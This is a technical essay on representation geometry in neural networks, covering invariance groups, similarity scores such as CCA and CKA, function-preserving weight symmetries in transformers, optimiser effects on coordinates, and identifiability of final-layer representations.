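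- An isometry cannot change the length of AB, which is 4, so this length is a fifth invariant.

For a layer of width 768 and 1,000 inputs, there are 768,000 numbers.

| Group | Free parameters | Invariants left on 1,000 inputs | Name for what is left in shape analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometries | 295,296 | 472,704 | size-and-shape |
| Similarity transformations | 295,297 | 472,703 | shape |
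| Affine maps | 590,592 | 177,408 | affine shape |

The names in the last column come from statistical shape analysis, which studies configurations of labelled points called landmarks. *Comparing Trajectories on the Size and Shape Space* (2015) explains that removing position and rotation from a configuration leaves its size-and-shape, and removing size as well leaves its shape. *Differential Geometry for Model Independent Analysis of Images and Other Non-Euclidean Data* (2018) has separate names for the versions that also remove reflections, such as "reflection similarity shape". Removing reflections doesn't change the counts, because a reflection adds no continuous parameter. Williams and colleagues applied these ideas to neural networks by treating each input as a landmark. In these terms, the Procrustes distance is the size-and-shape distance with reflections also removed.

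For activation spaces of dimension d = 768, isometry equivalence imposes 295,296 more conditions than affine equivalence, however many inputs there are. This is d(d+1)/2, the number of free entries in a symmetric d-by-d matrix. An inner product on the activation space is given by such a matrix, so the extra conditions together require that the affine map also carry one network's inner product onto the other's.

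With 1,000 inputs, affine equivalence leaves 23% of the numbers as invariants and isometry equivalence leaves 62%, but with 100,000 inputs both leave more than 99%. When the percentages are nearly equal, the important difference is that isometry equivalence lets us transfer angles and distances from one network to the other. Counting invariants also gives them all equal weight, including those that concern directions in which the activations barely vary.

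### With d + 1 inputs, affine equivalence is an empty claim

When n = d + 1, the activations have d² + d coordinates in total and an affine map has d² + d parameters, so no invariants remain. Any two representations are then affinely equivalent, provided that the activations in each are in *general position*, which here means that they do not all lie in one hyperplane. In each representation, the d displacements from the first activation to the others form a basis of the space, and for any two bases there is an invertible matrix that maps one to the other. The shift then maps the first activation in one representation to the first activation in the other. With fewer than d + 1 inputs, the same argument works if the displacements are independent, because we can extend them to a basis.

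For a layer of width 768, an affine map therefore fits perfectly on up to 769 inputs, even between a trained network's activations and random numbers. *A Numerical Algorithm for C2-splines on Symmetric Spaces* (2017) describes the same fact geometrically. The affine shapes of k + 1 points in d dimensions correspond to the d-dimensional subspaces of a k-dimensional space, and when k = d there is only one such subspace. Isometry equivalence on 769 inputs still requires 295,296 invariants to match, one for each distance between a pair of inputs.

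Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove the corresponding result for similarity scores. Their Theorem 1 applies to any score s with s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) whenever A is invertible. If X and Y are n-by-d matrices of rank n, which requires d ≥ n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so the score cannot distinguish X from Y.

We prove this by constructing a matrix A that turns X into Y. Because the rows of X are independent, we can add d − n rows to make an invertible d-by-d matrix X′. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

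Strictly, the theorem does not cover centred data, which Kornblith and colleagues use. The rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1. But the conclusion still holds for two centred matrices of rank n − 1. Their columns span the same space, which contains all lists of n numbers that sum to zero, so an invertible matrix again turns one into the other. This is why the limit is d + 1 inputs when the group includes shifts and d inputs when it does not.

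The limit matters in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than training examples. Kornblith and colleagues point out that comparing such layers using a score with this invariance would take more data than training the networks did. Yao and colleagues note that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a shared representation, also becomes nearly trivial if "shared" means affinely equivalent on too few inputs.

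Claims about properties become empty at the same point. Since all representations in general position are affinely equivalent on 769 inputs, a property that every affine map preserves is true of all of them or of none. For example, the 769 activations are linearly separable no matter how we label them, so a linear probe's perfect accuracy on its 769 training inputs is no evidence that the network encodes the label. Testing on new inputs solves the problem for both probes and affine maps, because a perfect fit on 769 inputs gives no reason to expect a good prediction for the next one unless there is a real relationship.

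### Unrelated representations can have a high similarity score

With slightly more than d + 1 inputs, an affine-invariant score can vary, but it is still not very informative. Kornblith and colleagues consider the mean squared canonical correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. For two centred matrices X and Y with d independent columns each, it equals tr(P_X P_Y)/d, where P_X and P_Y are the matrices that project onto the column spaces of X and Y, and tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries).

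We can work out the chance level for width 768 and 1,000 inputs by shuffling the rows of Y, which pairs each activation in X with the activation for a random input in Y. On average over all shuffles, every diagonal entry of P_Y has the same value a, and every other entry has the same value b. Two facts determine these values:

- The trace of a projection matrix is the dimension of the space it projects onto, so 1000a = 768.
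- Y is centred, so each row of P_Y sums to zero and a + 999b = 0.

These are the entries of 768/999 times the matrix that centres data. X is already centred, so centring it again changes nothing, and the average of tr(P_X P_Y) is therefore 768/999 times tr(P_X), or 768²/999. Dividing by d = 768 gives 768/999, or about 0.77.

Two unrelated representations therefore score about 0.77, and no pair of networks can score below about 0.70. After centring, each column space is a 768-dimensional subspace of a 999-dimensional space, so the two subspaces must overlap in at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions, and at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1. In general the chance level is d/(n − 1). At this width, reducing it to 0.1 takes 7,681 inputs, and reaching 0.01 takes 76,801.

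A raw CCA score means little without this baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes the same kind of shuffling for any similarity measure. The analyst recomputes the score on many shuffled copies of the data, then rescales the original score so that it is positive only if it exceeds the chance threshold for a chosen significance level.

A smaller group usually lowers the chance level but doesn't remove it. Linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the Gram matrices of two representations and is invariant under similarity transformations. Applying the shuffling argument to Gram matrices gives an average CKA of √(r_X r_Y)/(n − 1), where r is the *participation ratio*, (tr K)²/tr(K²) for a Gram matrix K, which measures how many directions the variance is spread over. For random noise of width 768 on 1,000 inputs, r is about 434, so the chance level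 is about 0.43. If the variance is spread evenly over only 20 directions, the chance level is 0.02. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of features to samples and can indicate spurious similarity.

In convolutional networks, Williams and colleagues found, as expected, that distances allowing more transformations needed more inputs to settle. One of their distances allows rotations that mix all channels and image positions, which gives it a very large number of free parameters. This distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

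### Four things to specify in a property claim

For property claims, Yao and colleagues propose that researchers specify four things:

- the *group*, meaning the changes of coordinates that do not count as a difference;
- the *object* that the analysis extracts, such as a displacement, a readout direction or a subspace, and how it transforms;
- the *procedure* that computes the object from the activations;
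- the *predicate*, meaning what the researcher asserts about the object.

Suppose we subtract the mean activation on present-tense sentences from the mean on past-tense sentences to get a displacement v. Affine maps preserve the claim that v is parallel to the same displacement for French sentences. Similarity transformations also preserve the claim that v is perpendicular to the singular-to-plural displacement. Only isometries preserve the claim that v is longer than 5.

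The procedure needs its own entry because two procedures can produce the same kind of object but be compatible with different groups of transformations. A difference of means and a leading principal component are both directions in activation space, but only the principal component requires an inner product, because finding it involves ranking directions by variance.

Yao and colleagues then set two conditions. First, the procedure F must be equivariant and the predicate P invariant. For a representation φ and any transformation g in the group, this gives P(F(g·φ)) = P(g·F(φ)) = P(F(φ)), so the claim's truth does not depend on the coordinates. Second, the group must contain every change of coordinates that the architecture allows without changing the network's output. Similarly, in machine vision, the way a camera forms images determines which transformations relate two photographs of the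 same scene.

Every claim meets the first condition if the group contains only the identity, so Yao and colleagues define the strength of a claim as the largest group under which it holds. Stating the claim for a smaller group is correct but understates the result.

This definition measures how few assumptions a claim needs, not how informative the claim is. For example, the claim that a gap at least 2 wide separates past-tense from present-tense activations implies that a hyperplane separates them, so it is logically stronger. But only isometries preserve the gap's width, whereas all affine maps preserve separability, so the definition ranks separability higher. It also ranks trivial claims highest, such as the claim that the activations span at least zero dimensions. Group size is therefore a good way to compare two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, but a poor way to rank different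 conclusions.

### Analyses with several steps

Most analyses combine several steps, and each step may respect a different group. Yao and colleagues prove that if every step is equivariant under a common group and the final predicate is invariant under it, the whole analysis satisfies the first condition for that group. The analysis is therefore normally limited by the step that respects the smallest group. For example, estimating a direction from a difference of means respects affine maps, comparing it with another direction by cosine respects similarity transformations, and using its norm to set the size of an intervention respects isometries. The result of an analysis that combines all three steps is guaranteed only under isometries.

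Some combinations of steps are invariant to more transformations than their most restrictive step is on its own. Cosine similarity, for example, becomes invariant to shifts if the activations are centred first. If they are whitened first, it becomes invariant to every affine map, because whitening reduces any affine difference to a rotation or reflection, which leaves cosines unchanged.

The order of the steps matters. SVCCA (singular vector CCA), a method by Raghu and colleagues, first discards the principal components with the least variance and then applies CCA. The discarding step is not affine-invariant, although CCA is, and CCA cannot recover what that step discards. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, one encoding topic with variance 4 and the other encoding tense with variance 1. If SVCCA keeps enough components to explain 75% of the variance, it keeps only topic. An affine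 map that multiplies the tense unit by 10 raises its variance to 100, and SVCCA then keeps only tense.

Sometimes a single estimate serves two purposes that require different groups. In studying why language models refuse harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a difference of means. They added it to activations at its original length, and they also removed the activations' component along its direction. Addition is consistent under every affine map, because h + v becomes h′ + Av. Removing a component requires a notion of right angle, which not every affine map preserves. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues do not dispute that. They object that Arditi and colleagues present the two results together as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the two uses treat the direction as different kinds of object.

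### Is the scheme worth its cost?

The scheme comes from a position paper that reports no new experiments. Readers can check the short proofs of the paper's propositions, but whether researchers should adopt the scheme is a matter of judgement.

Yao and colleagues concede that it narrows some conclusions and that some comparisons need an extra map between two kinds of object. Other quantities turn out to be properties of a representation together with a chosen inner product, not of the representation alone. They argue that a researcher can't always avoid these problems by declaring isometries as the group, which would make angles and lengths legitimate, because the second condition rules out that choice wherever the architecture allows more than isometries.

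They also consider the objection that the scheme only relabels assumptions researchers already make. They reply by pointing to a disagreement about whether language models represent separate concepts as perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues specify an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can produce the same effect. Once the inner product is explicit, the two sides can argue about which inner product supports the claim and why.

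This reply shows that naming the inner product is useful. It supports the full four-part scheme less strongly, since Park and colleagues named their inner product without using the scheme. Cases like SVCCA are a better argument for the other parts, because each step looks harmless by itself and the problem appears only when someone checks the whole analysis against one group.

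## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's output unchanged?

The changes of coordinates that an architecture allows depend on where in the network we read the representation, so we have to consider each location separately. Any claim about the model must hold under the changes allowed at the location it concerns.

A *function-preserving change* is a change of weights that alters activations but leaves the output the same for every input. Suppose one such change turns a right angle between two displacements into a 60-degree angle. Both networks compute the same function, so the function does not determine the angle, which describes only one setting of the weights. Yao and colleagues state as a proposition that a claim about activations does not describe a property of the function if a function-preserving change can change whether the claim is true.

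Keeping a network's outputs unchanged for every input is a much stricter condition than keeping them unchanged on a finite batch, as Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) show in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If a layer has more hidden units than the batch has inputs, one can usually change one unit's weights at will and adjust the outgoing weights of a few others so that the outputs on the batch stay exactly the same, though the outputs on other inputs may change.

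A quantity that stays the same under all function-preserving changes need not determine the function. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* describes a corrupted language model whose activations were pushed back towards the original's until the CKA score at each layer was about 0.99. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. The output depends on both the activations and the weights applied to them.

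### Activations between two linear layers

The largest freedom occurs where one linear layer produces the activations and another reads them, with nothing in between. Let h = Vx + a be the activation and y = Wh + b the output. For any invertible matrix A and shift t, we can replace

- V by AV and a by Aa + t, so the activation becomes h′ = Ah + t;
- W by WA⁻¹ and b by b − WA⁻¹t, so the output is still y.

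Any transformation in the full affine group can therefore be applied at this reading point without changing the output, as long as the weights and biases that follow are adjusted to compensate. A network without bias terms cannot compensate for the translation t, so only multiplication by the matrix A is allowed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this matrix version as the basic example in its survey of such symmetries.

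Transformers often contain two linear layers in a row, which would be pointless in a plain network because one layer could replace both. For example, the fine-tuning method LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The r outputs of A go directly to B, with no nonlinearity in between.

An invertible affine change of coordinates on an attention head's value vectors can also leave the network's output unchanged. The head averages value vectors over the tokens, and an output matrix then reads the average. Because the averaging weights sum to 1, averaging commutes with any affine map, so the output matrix can undo the linear part A and the output bias can undo the translation t. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives the linear part of this symmetry separately for each head.

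### Hidden units behind a nonlinearity

With a nonlinearity σ between the two layers, the next layer cannot undo most changes of coordinates. Under the general condition in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a matrix A on the incoming side can leave the output unchanged if there is an invertible matrix B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ then cancels B. Godfrey and colleagues (2022) traced many of the known symmetries to this property of activation functions.

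For ReLU, multiplying an input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's function. Reordering the units doesn't change the function either. We can show briefly that no other matrix meets the condition. Here aᵢ denotes column i of A, and eᵢ denotes the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

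1. For z = −eᵢ, ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(−aᵢ) has to be zero too. No entry of A can therefore be negative.
2. For z = eᵢ, ReLU(aᵢ) = Beᵢ. Since aᵢ has no negative entries, column i of B is aᵢ as well.
3. For z = eᵢ − eⱼ, the condition becomes ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ. Wherever aᵢ has a positive entry, aⱼ must have a zero.

Each row of A therefore has only one non-zero entry, and it is positive, which makes A a reordering combined with positive rescaling.

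Rescaling a single unit can change the cosine between two activation vectors. The activations (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the first unit by 10 turns them into (10, 1) and (10, 0) and raises the cosine to 0.995. Of the three nested groups, only the affine group contains such a change. But the architecture allows far fewer changes here than the affine group contains. The allowed changes preserve some properties that a general affine map would destroy, including whether a given unit is active on a given input and the share of units that are zero.

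Other nonlinearities allow different changes. With tanh, we can flip a unit's sign or reorder the units, and Zhao and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that these are often the only function-preserving changes. Both are isometries, so they preserve the norms of hidden activations and the cosines between them. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not allow rescaling, since GELU(2z) is not 2·GELU(z). Gated layers allow rescaling because they apply the nonlinearity to one linear function of the input and multiply the result by another. We can scale the second function by any non-zero number and compensate in the outgoing weights.

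### Queries and keys

An attention head computes a query q at one token and a key k at another, and their inner product q · k determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Replacing q by Λq and k by Λ⁻ᵀk, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves this score unchanged because (Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = q · k. Keys therefore relate to queries as readout directions do to activations. In a head of width 128, Λ has 128² = 16,384 free parameters.

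If the keys have a bias term, we can also shift all of them by a vector t without changing the output. This adds q · t to every score of a given query, and adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the attention weights that softmax computes from them. Shifting the queries by t can change the weights, because it adds t · k to each score, and t · k differs from key to key.

Most current language models use *rotary position encoding*, which divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. The score for a query and a key that are τ positions apart becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) is the combined rotation. Yao and colleagues work out what remains of the freedom. If queries change by Λ and keys by Λ′, the scores stay the same only if

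ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.

Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ, as before, and substituting this back shows that Λ′ must commute with every R(τ). Λ′ therefore cannot mix pairs that rotate at different speeds, and within each pair it can only rotate and scale. Each pair has two free parameters, an angle and a scale, so a head of width 128 has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. (If several pairs rotated at the same speed, the group would be larger.) A constant shift of the keys no longer leaves the output unchanged, because R(τ) rotates the shift by a different amount at each distance.

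This much smaller group still does not preserve the cosines between keys. Each pair of coordinates can be scaled independently, so doubling the first pair in every key and halving it in every query can change those cosines while leaving every score the same. Only comparisons within one pair are safe, because the changes there are similarity transformations without a shift, which preserve the angle between two keys and the ratio of their lengths.

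Some models normalise queries and keys by dividing each vector by its root mean square before the rotary step and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. The division restricts which matrices can be applied to the raw keys without changing the attention scores. Such a matrix must multiply every key's length by the same factor, so it must be a rotation or reflection times a scale.

The gains, however, restore some of the lost freedom to change coordinates. We can multiply the gain on one coordinate of the keys by c and divide the matching gain on the queries by c without changing the network's output. With rotary encoding, both coordinates of a pair need the same c. These changes affect cosines between normalised keys only if we compute the cosines after applying the gains.

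### The residual stream

In a *pre-norm* transformer, each attention or feed-forward block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Recent language models usually normalise with *RMSNorm*, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the whole stream can be rotated or reflected without changing the output. The proof first removes the norm's gains. Because a linear layer always reads the normalised copy, that layer's weights can be multiplied by the gains and the gains set to 1. The norm then only rescales the activation by a factor that depends on its length. A rotation or reflection Q preserves length, so normalising Qh gives the same result as normalising h and then applying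 Q.

The rest of the proof follows the stream through the network:

1. Multiply every token embedding by Q, so the stream starts at Qh instead of h.
2. Multiply the weights with which each block reads the stream by Qᵀ on the right. Since QᵀQ = I, the block computes exactly what it did before.
3. Multiply each block's output weights and output bias by Q. The block then adds Qz where it used to add z, and the stream becomes Qh + Qz = Q(h + z).
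4. Multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, by Qᵀ on the right. The scores are the same as before.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* more cautiously states that learned gains restrict the exact symmetry to the rotations that commute with them. This is true if the gains stay in the norm layers, but moving them into the next weights removes the restriction. The minor drawback is that a model that uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them then has to keep two separate copies, since the last norm's gains go into only the scoring copy.

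Q has to be the same at every layer because each block's output z is added to the stream h, and h + z makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a separate rotation for each block because the main directions of variance differed from block to block. This required inserting an extra matrix into the skip connection around each block, so the result was no longer an ordinary transformer. In *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) use the same construction on Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models.

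Yao and colleagues warn against carrying a direction from one layer to another just because both have d coordinates, since the two reading points may allow different changes of coordinates. In a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, both points share the same rotation, so the cosine between a displacement at layer 5 and one at layer 20 is invariant under it. This invariance does not show whether later blocks use the two directions in the same way.

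The variance along a direction in the stream is the same in all rotated versions of the network, but it is an imperfect guide to how much the network's output depends on that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream onto its principal components, which doesn't change the predictions. They then make the model smaller by deleting the components with the least variance, which does. Thrash and colleagues chose which directions to delete using the output's sensitivity to each direction as well as the variance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 10% compression, this reduced the divergence from the original model's predictions from 0.75 to 0.40.

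### LayerNorm and norms on a block's output

Older transformers such as GPT-2 use *LayerNorm*, which first subtracts the mean of an activation's d coordinates from each one. This removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation that moved some other direction onto the all-ones vector would make LayerNorm delete information the network uses. Van Nierop shows that, while LayerNorm stays in place, only rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed leave the network's output unchanged.

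Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the mean subtraction into the embeddings and each block's output weights, so that their outputs have no component along the all-ones direction. LayerNorm's input then already has zero mean, so one can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, after which every rotation is allowed.

Their conversion also shows that the component along the all-ones direction has no effect on the output. A LayerNorm model would make the same predictions if we added 100 to every coordinate of every token embedding, though its raw activations would then look almost parallel. The predictions would also stay the same if we added a different constant for each token. That change is not even an affine map, since it depends on the input and not just on the activation. Before computing norms or cosines in such a model, one should subtract from each activation the mean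 of its own coordinates. This differs from centring, which subtracts the mean over inputs.

van Nierop counts the redundant parameters that these symmetries create. For GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, he finds 1,473,409, or 1.3%. Of these, 589,824 come from the queries and keys, the same number from the values, and 293,761 from the rotation of the stream. He also gives 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. That figure is too high, because LLaMA uses rotary encoding and he counts a full invertible matrix for the queries and keys of each head. With the smaller group, the total is about 118 million.

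Some transformers also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. If this extra norm has learned gains, we can't fold them into the next weights, because the next operation is the addition. Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains and z the normalised output, so the block adds Dz to the stream. If we rotate the stream by Q, the block must add QDz instead. We can only replace the gains with D′ and rotate the block's output weights by P, so we need QD = D′P. If all gains are equal, P = Q works for every rotation. If they all differ in absolute value, Q can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

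The gains, not the normalising, therefore break the rotational symmetry. They make the computation depend on the stream's coordinate axes, so properties of single coordinates can be properties of the function itself.

### The length of the stream is not fixed

Ashkboos and colleagues prove only the case of rotations and reflections, but we can derive a similar result for scale. In a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, suppose we multiply the token embeddings and each block's output weights and biases by the same factor c > 0, and leave the weights that read the residual stream unchanged. The stream then starts at ch instead of h. RMSNorm gives the same result for both, so each block's scaled output weights and biases make it add cz instead of z. The stream becomes c(h + z), and the final norm removes c, so the model's next-token scores don't change.

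In practice, RMSNorm divides by √(m + ε), where m is the mean square of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling the activation by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². With m = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and c = 2, this changes the normalised activation by less than one part in a million. The error matters only if m is close to ε. Multiplying ε by c² as well would make the result exact.

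When an activation is multiplied by a factor c, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* divides the next layer's weights by c to compensate. This leaves the output unchanged if the activation feeds directly into a linear layer. If there is a normalization layer in between, it already removes the factor, so dividing the weights by c would change the output.

The function therefore does not determine the length of a residual-stream activation. But c, like Q, must be the same at every layer, so the function-preserving changes found so far keep all ratios of lengths. If the activation is ten times as long at layer 30 as at layer 3, it remains so after the change. The ratio between the length of a block's output and the length of the stream it is added to also stays the same.

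At this reading point, a matrix A can leave the output unchanged only if it is a rotation or reflection times a constant s. The next linear layer can undo A only if RMSNorm divides Ah and h by amounts in a constant ratio, which requires ‖Ah‖ = s‖h‖ for every h. A shift, which can change cosines between raw activations, would not work because it would change some lengths more than others. Function-preserving changes here therefore leave those cosines unchanged.

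| Reading point | Function-preserving changes | Smallest of the three groups that contains them | Do they preserve cosines between raw activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers with biases | any invertible matrix, any shift | affine maps | no |
| ReLU hidden units | reordering, positive rescaling of single units | affine maps | no |
| tanh hidden units | reordering, sign flips | isometries | yes |
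| Queries or keys without rotary encoding | any invertible matrix; for keys with a bias, also a shift | affine maps | no |
| Queries or keys with rotary encoding | a separate scale and rotation for each pair of coordinates | affine maps | no |
| Residual stream, pre-norm with RMSNorm | one rotation or reflection and one scale for all layers | similarity transformations | yes |

The list of changes in each row may be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that ReLU networks have symmetries beyond the well-known rescaling, and that nobody has shown the known lists to be complete for most other architectures. Finding another symmetry could remove properties from the list of facts about the function, but could not add any.

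### Cain's inserted maps

The matrices that Cain inserted before the last layer did not change what his two networks compute, because he adjusted the last layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, and the largest difference in any output score was around 10⁻⁵, which is rounding error. The geometry did change:

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer perceptron | small convolutional network, 68% test accuracy |
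| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The overlap is almost equal in the two networks, again about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, although the cosines changed far less in the second. The average change in cosine over all pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether neighbours stay the same. The closest candidates often have almost the same cosine, so a small change can reorder them.

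When Cain raised the condition number of the inserted matrix to 20 on CIFAR-10, the overlap fell to 0.63, so about 7.7 of ten neighbours remained.

The predictions stay the same by construction, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh for any invertible A. The experiments measure only the size of the distortion, in two small classifiers with a change at a single layer. Cain concludes more broadly that a network's function determines its representations only up to an invertible matrix. But his construction sometimes requires changing the architecture. If the activations come out of a ReLU, no setting of the earlier weights produces Ah for a general A, so the network needs an extra linear layer to apply A. Without that layer, only reordering and positive rescaling of the units are possible. This narrows his conclusion more than it undermines it, because unequal rescaling can also have a condition number of 20 and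 distort cosines.

In the residual stream, however, the architecture allows only maps with a condition number of 1, so the distortions in these experiments cannot occur. Cain names residual paths and normalisation layers as possible sources of extra structure.

### Training depends on coordinates

One objection is that these alternative settings of the weights are hypothetical. We have one trained network, in particular coordinates, and the outcome of training depends on the coordinates used. If so, the geometry of the network's activations may reflect something real even where the function does not determine it. Kornblith and colleagues had such effects in mind when they argued against treating representations as equivalent whenever an invertible map relates them.

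A change of coordinates can alter the effect of a gradient descent step. Suppose a linear layer predicts w · h, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on an input with activation h₁. A step on that input with learning rate η changes w by −ηgh₁, which changes the prediction on a second input with activation h₂ by −ηg(h₁ · h₂). In transformed coordinates h′ = Ah, with w adjusted to keep the original predictions unchanged, a step on the first input with the same learning rate changes the second prediction by −ηg(Ah₁ · Ah₂).

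Rotations and reflections preserve the inner product between inputs, so training proceeds as before. Scaling every coordinate by s multiplies the change in output from a gradient step by s², which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². Any other matrix changes which inputs influence one another during training. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 10 makes its contribution to the inner product 100 times as large, so the layer learns from that coordinate much faster.

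If two weight matrices affect the output only through their product BA, replacing B by BG⁻¹ and A by GA leaves the function unchanged. Gradient descent, however, singles out particular coordinates. In the limit of small steps with equal learning rates, the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with the language model Claude Opus 5.5, applies this known conservation law to LoRA. If the initial value is close to zero, training ends near a solution with BᵀB = AAᵀ. When these matrices are invertible, only rotations and reflections G preserve that equation. The starting weights and the optimiser therefore determine much of the choice of coordinates, which the function alone does not fix. Finite steps make the conserved quantity drift, and the law does not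 cover Adam.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, depends on the choice of coordinate axes. It divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of that coordinate's gradient. On the first step, all coordinates therefore move by the same amount and only the signs differ. For the gradient (1, 0.1), Adam moves along (1, 1), ignoring the overall sign and the learning rate. If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates that is a step along the first axis. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after one more step.

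Li and colleagues state that, for LoRA, plain gradient descent treats the matrix G consistently exactly when G is a rotation or reflection, whereas Adam does so only when G reorders coordinates or flips their signs. Rotating the residual stream likewise preserves the network's current function but changes how it trains under Adam, so the axes of a trained stream may be special even though the output does not depend on them.

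There is some evidence that this dependence matters in practice. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotate each gradient matrix, apply an optimiser that is sensitive to axes, and rotate the result back. In their own benchmarks, which went up to 8 billion active parameters, training was 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The rotation would make no difference if the choice of axes had no effect. The comparison measures training speed, not how the trained activations differ.

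The special axes also depend on the optimiser. In its idealised form, the newer optimiser Muon sets all singular values of a gradient matrix to 1, an operation that commutes with rotations. But Gong and colleagues note that training with such methods commonly still uses Adam-style updates for the token embeddings, and these embeddings are added directly to the residual stream.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network. But they argue that if function-preserving changes can alter a property, it belongs to the weights together with the procedure that produced them. Anyone who attributes the property to something more general has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

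This seems the right way to divide the work, although stability across seeds would only tell us about a particular training recipe. Changing the optimiser could remove that stability, and so could rewriting the weights after training, as Ashkboos and colleagues do. For key vectors and ReLU units, the requirement applies even to cosines. For the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, it applies to absolute lengths and claims about single coordinates.

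## How far does training determine a representation?

A function-preserving change turns one network into another with the same output but different activations. Conversely, if two models agree on every prediction, their activations might have to be related by a simple transformation, or they might be entirely unrelated. *Identifiability* is the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal representation. A representation is identifiable up to a group of transformations if, whenever two models have the same output distribution, some transformation in the group turns one representation into the other.

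### Equal probabilities leave one matrix undetermined

Language models and most classifiers end with a linear layer and a softmax. Let h(x) be the activation that this last layer reads for input x, and let w(y) be the *output vector* of token y, whose inner product with h(x) is the token's score. The model's probability for y is

p(y | x) = exp(w(y) · h(x)) / Σ exp(w(z) · h(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models of this form have the same width d and the same probabilities for every input, a single invertible matrix relates their final activations. With primes for the second model, the proof has four steps:

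1. Choose any token y₀ as a pivot. The denominators cancel in the log-ratio log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), which equals (w(y) − w(y₀)) · h(x).
2. The two models have the same probabilities, so (w′(y) − w′(y₀)) · h′(x) = (w(y) − w(y₀)) · h(x) for all x and y.
3. Choose d more tokens and make their differences from the pivot the columns of a matrix L, and likewise L′. Then L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, h′(x) = Ah(x) with A = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ.

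The matrix A is the same for all inputs x. Both sides of step 3 equal a list of d log-ratios, which anyone can compute from the probabilities alone. In every model with these probabilities, the final activations are an invertible linear function of that list.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement in step 4 the *diversity condition*. It requires d + 1 tokens whose output vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane. A classifier with ten classes can therefore meet it only if its last activation has at most nine coordinates. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so it needs 769 such tokens, and its vocabulary has about 50,000.

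To see how the output vectors are related, we substitute h′(x) = Ah(x) into step 2. If the activations span the whole space, the result is

w′(y) = A⁻ᵀw(y) + c,

with the same vector c for every token. The output vectors therefore have a shift ambiguity that the activations lack, just as an attention head without rotary encoding tolerates a shift of its keys but not of its queries. The shift c adds the same amount, c · h(x), to every token's score, whereas shifting the activations by t would add t · w(y), which differs between tokens. (The appendix by Roeder and colleagues relates the output vectors by a matrix alone and so misses c.)

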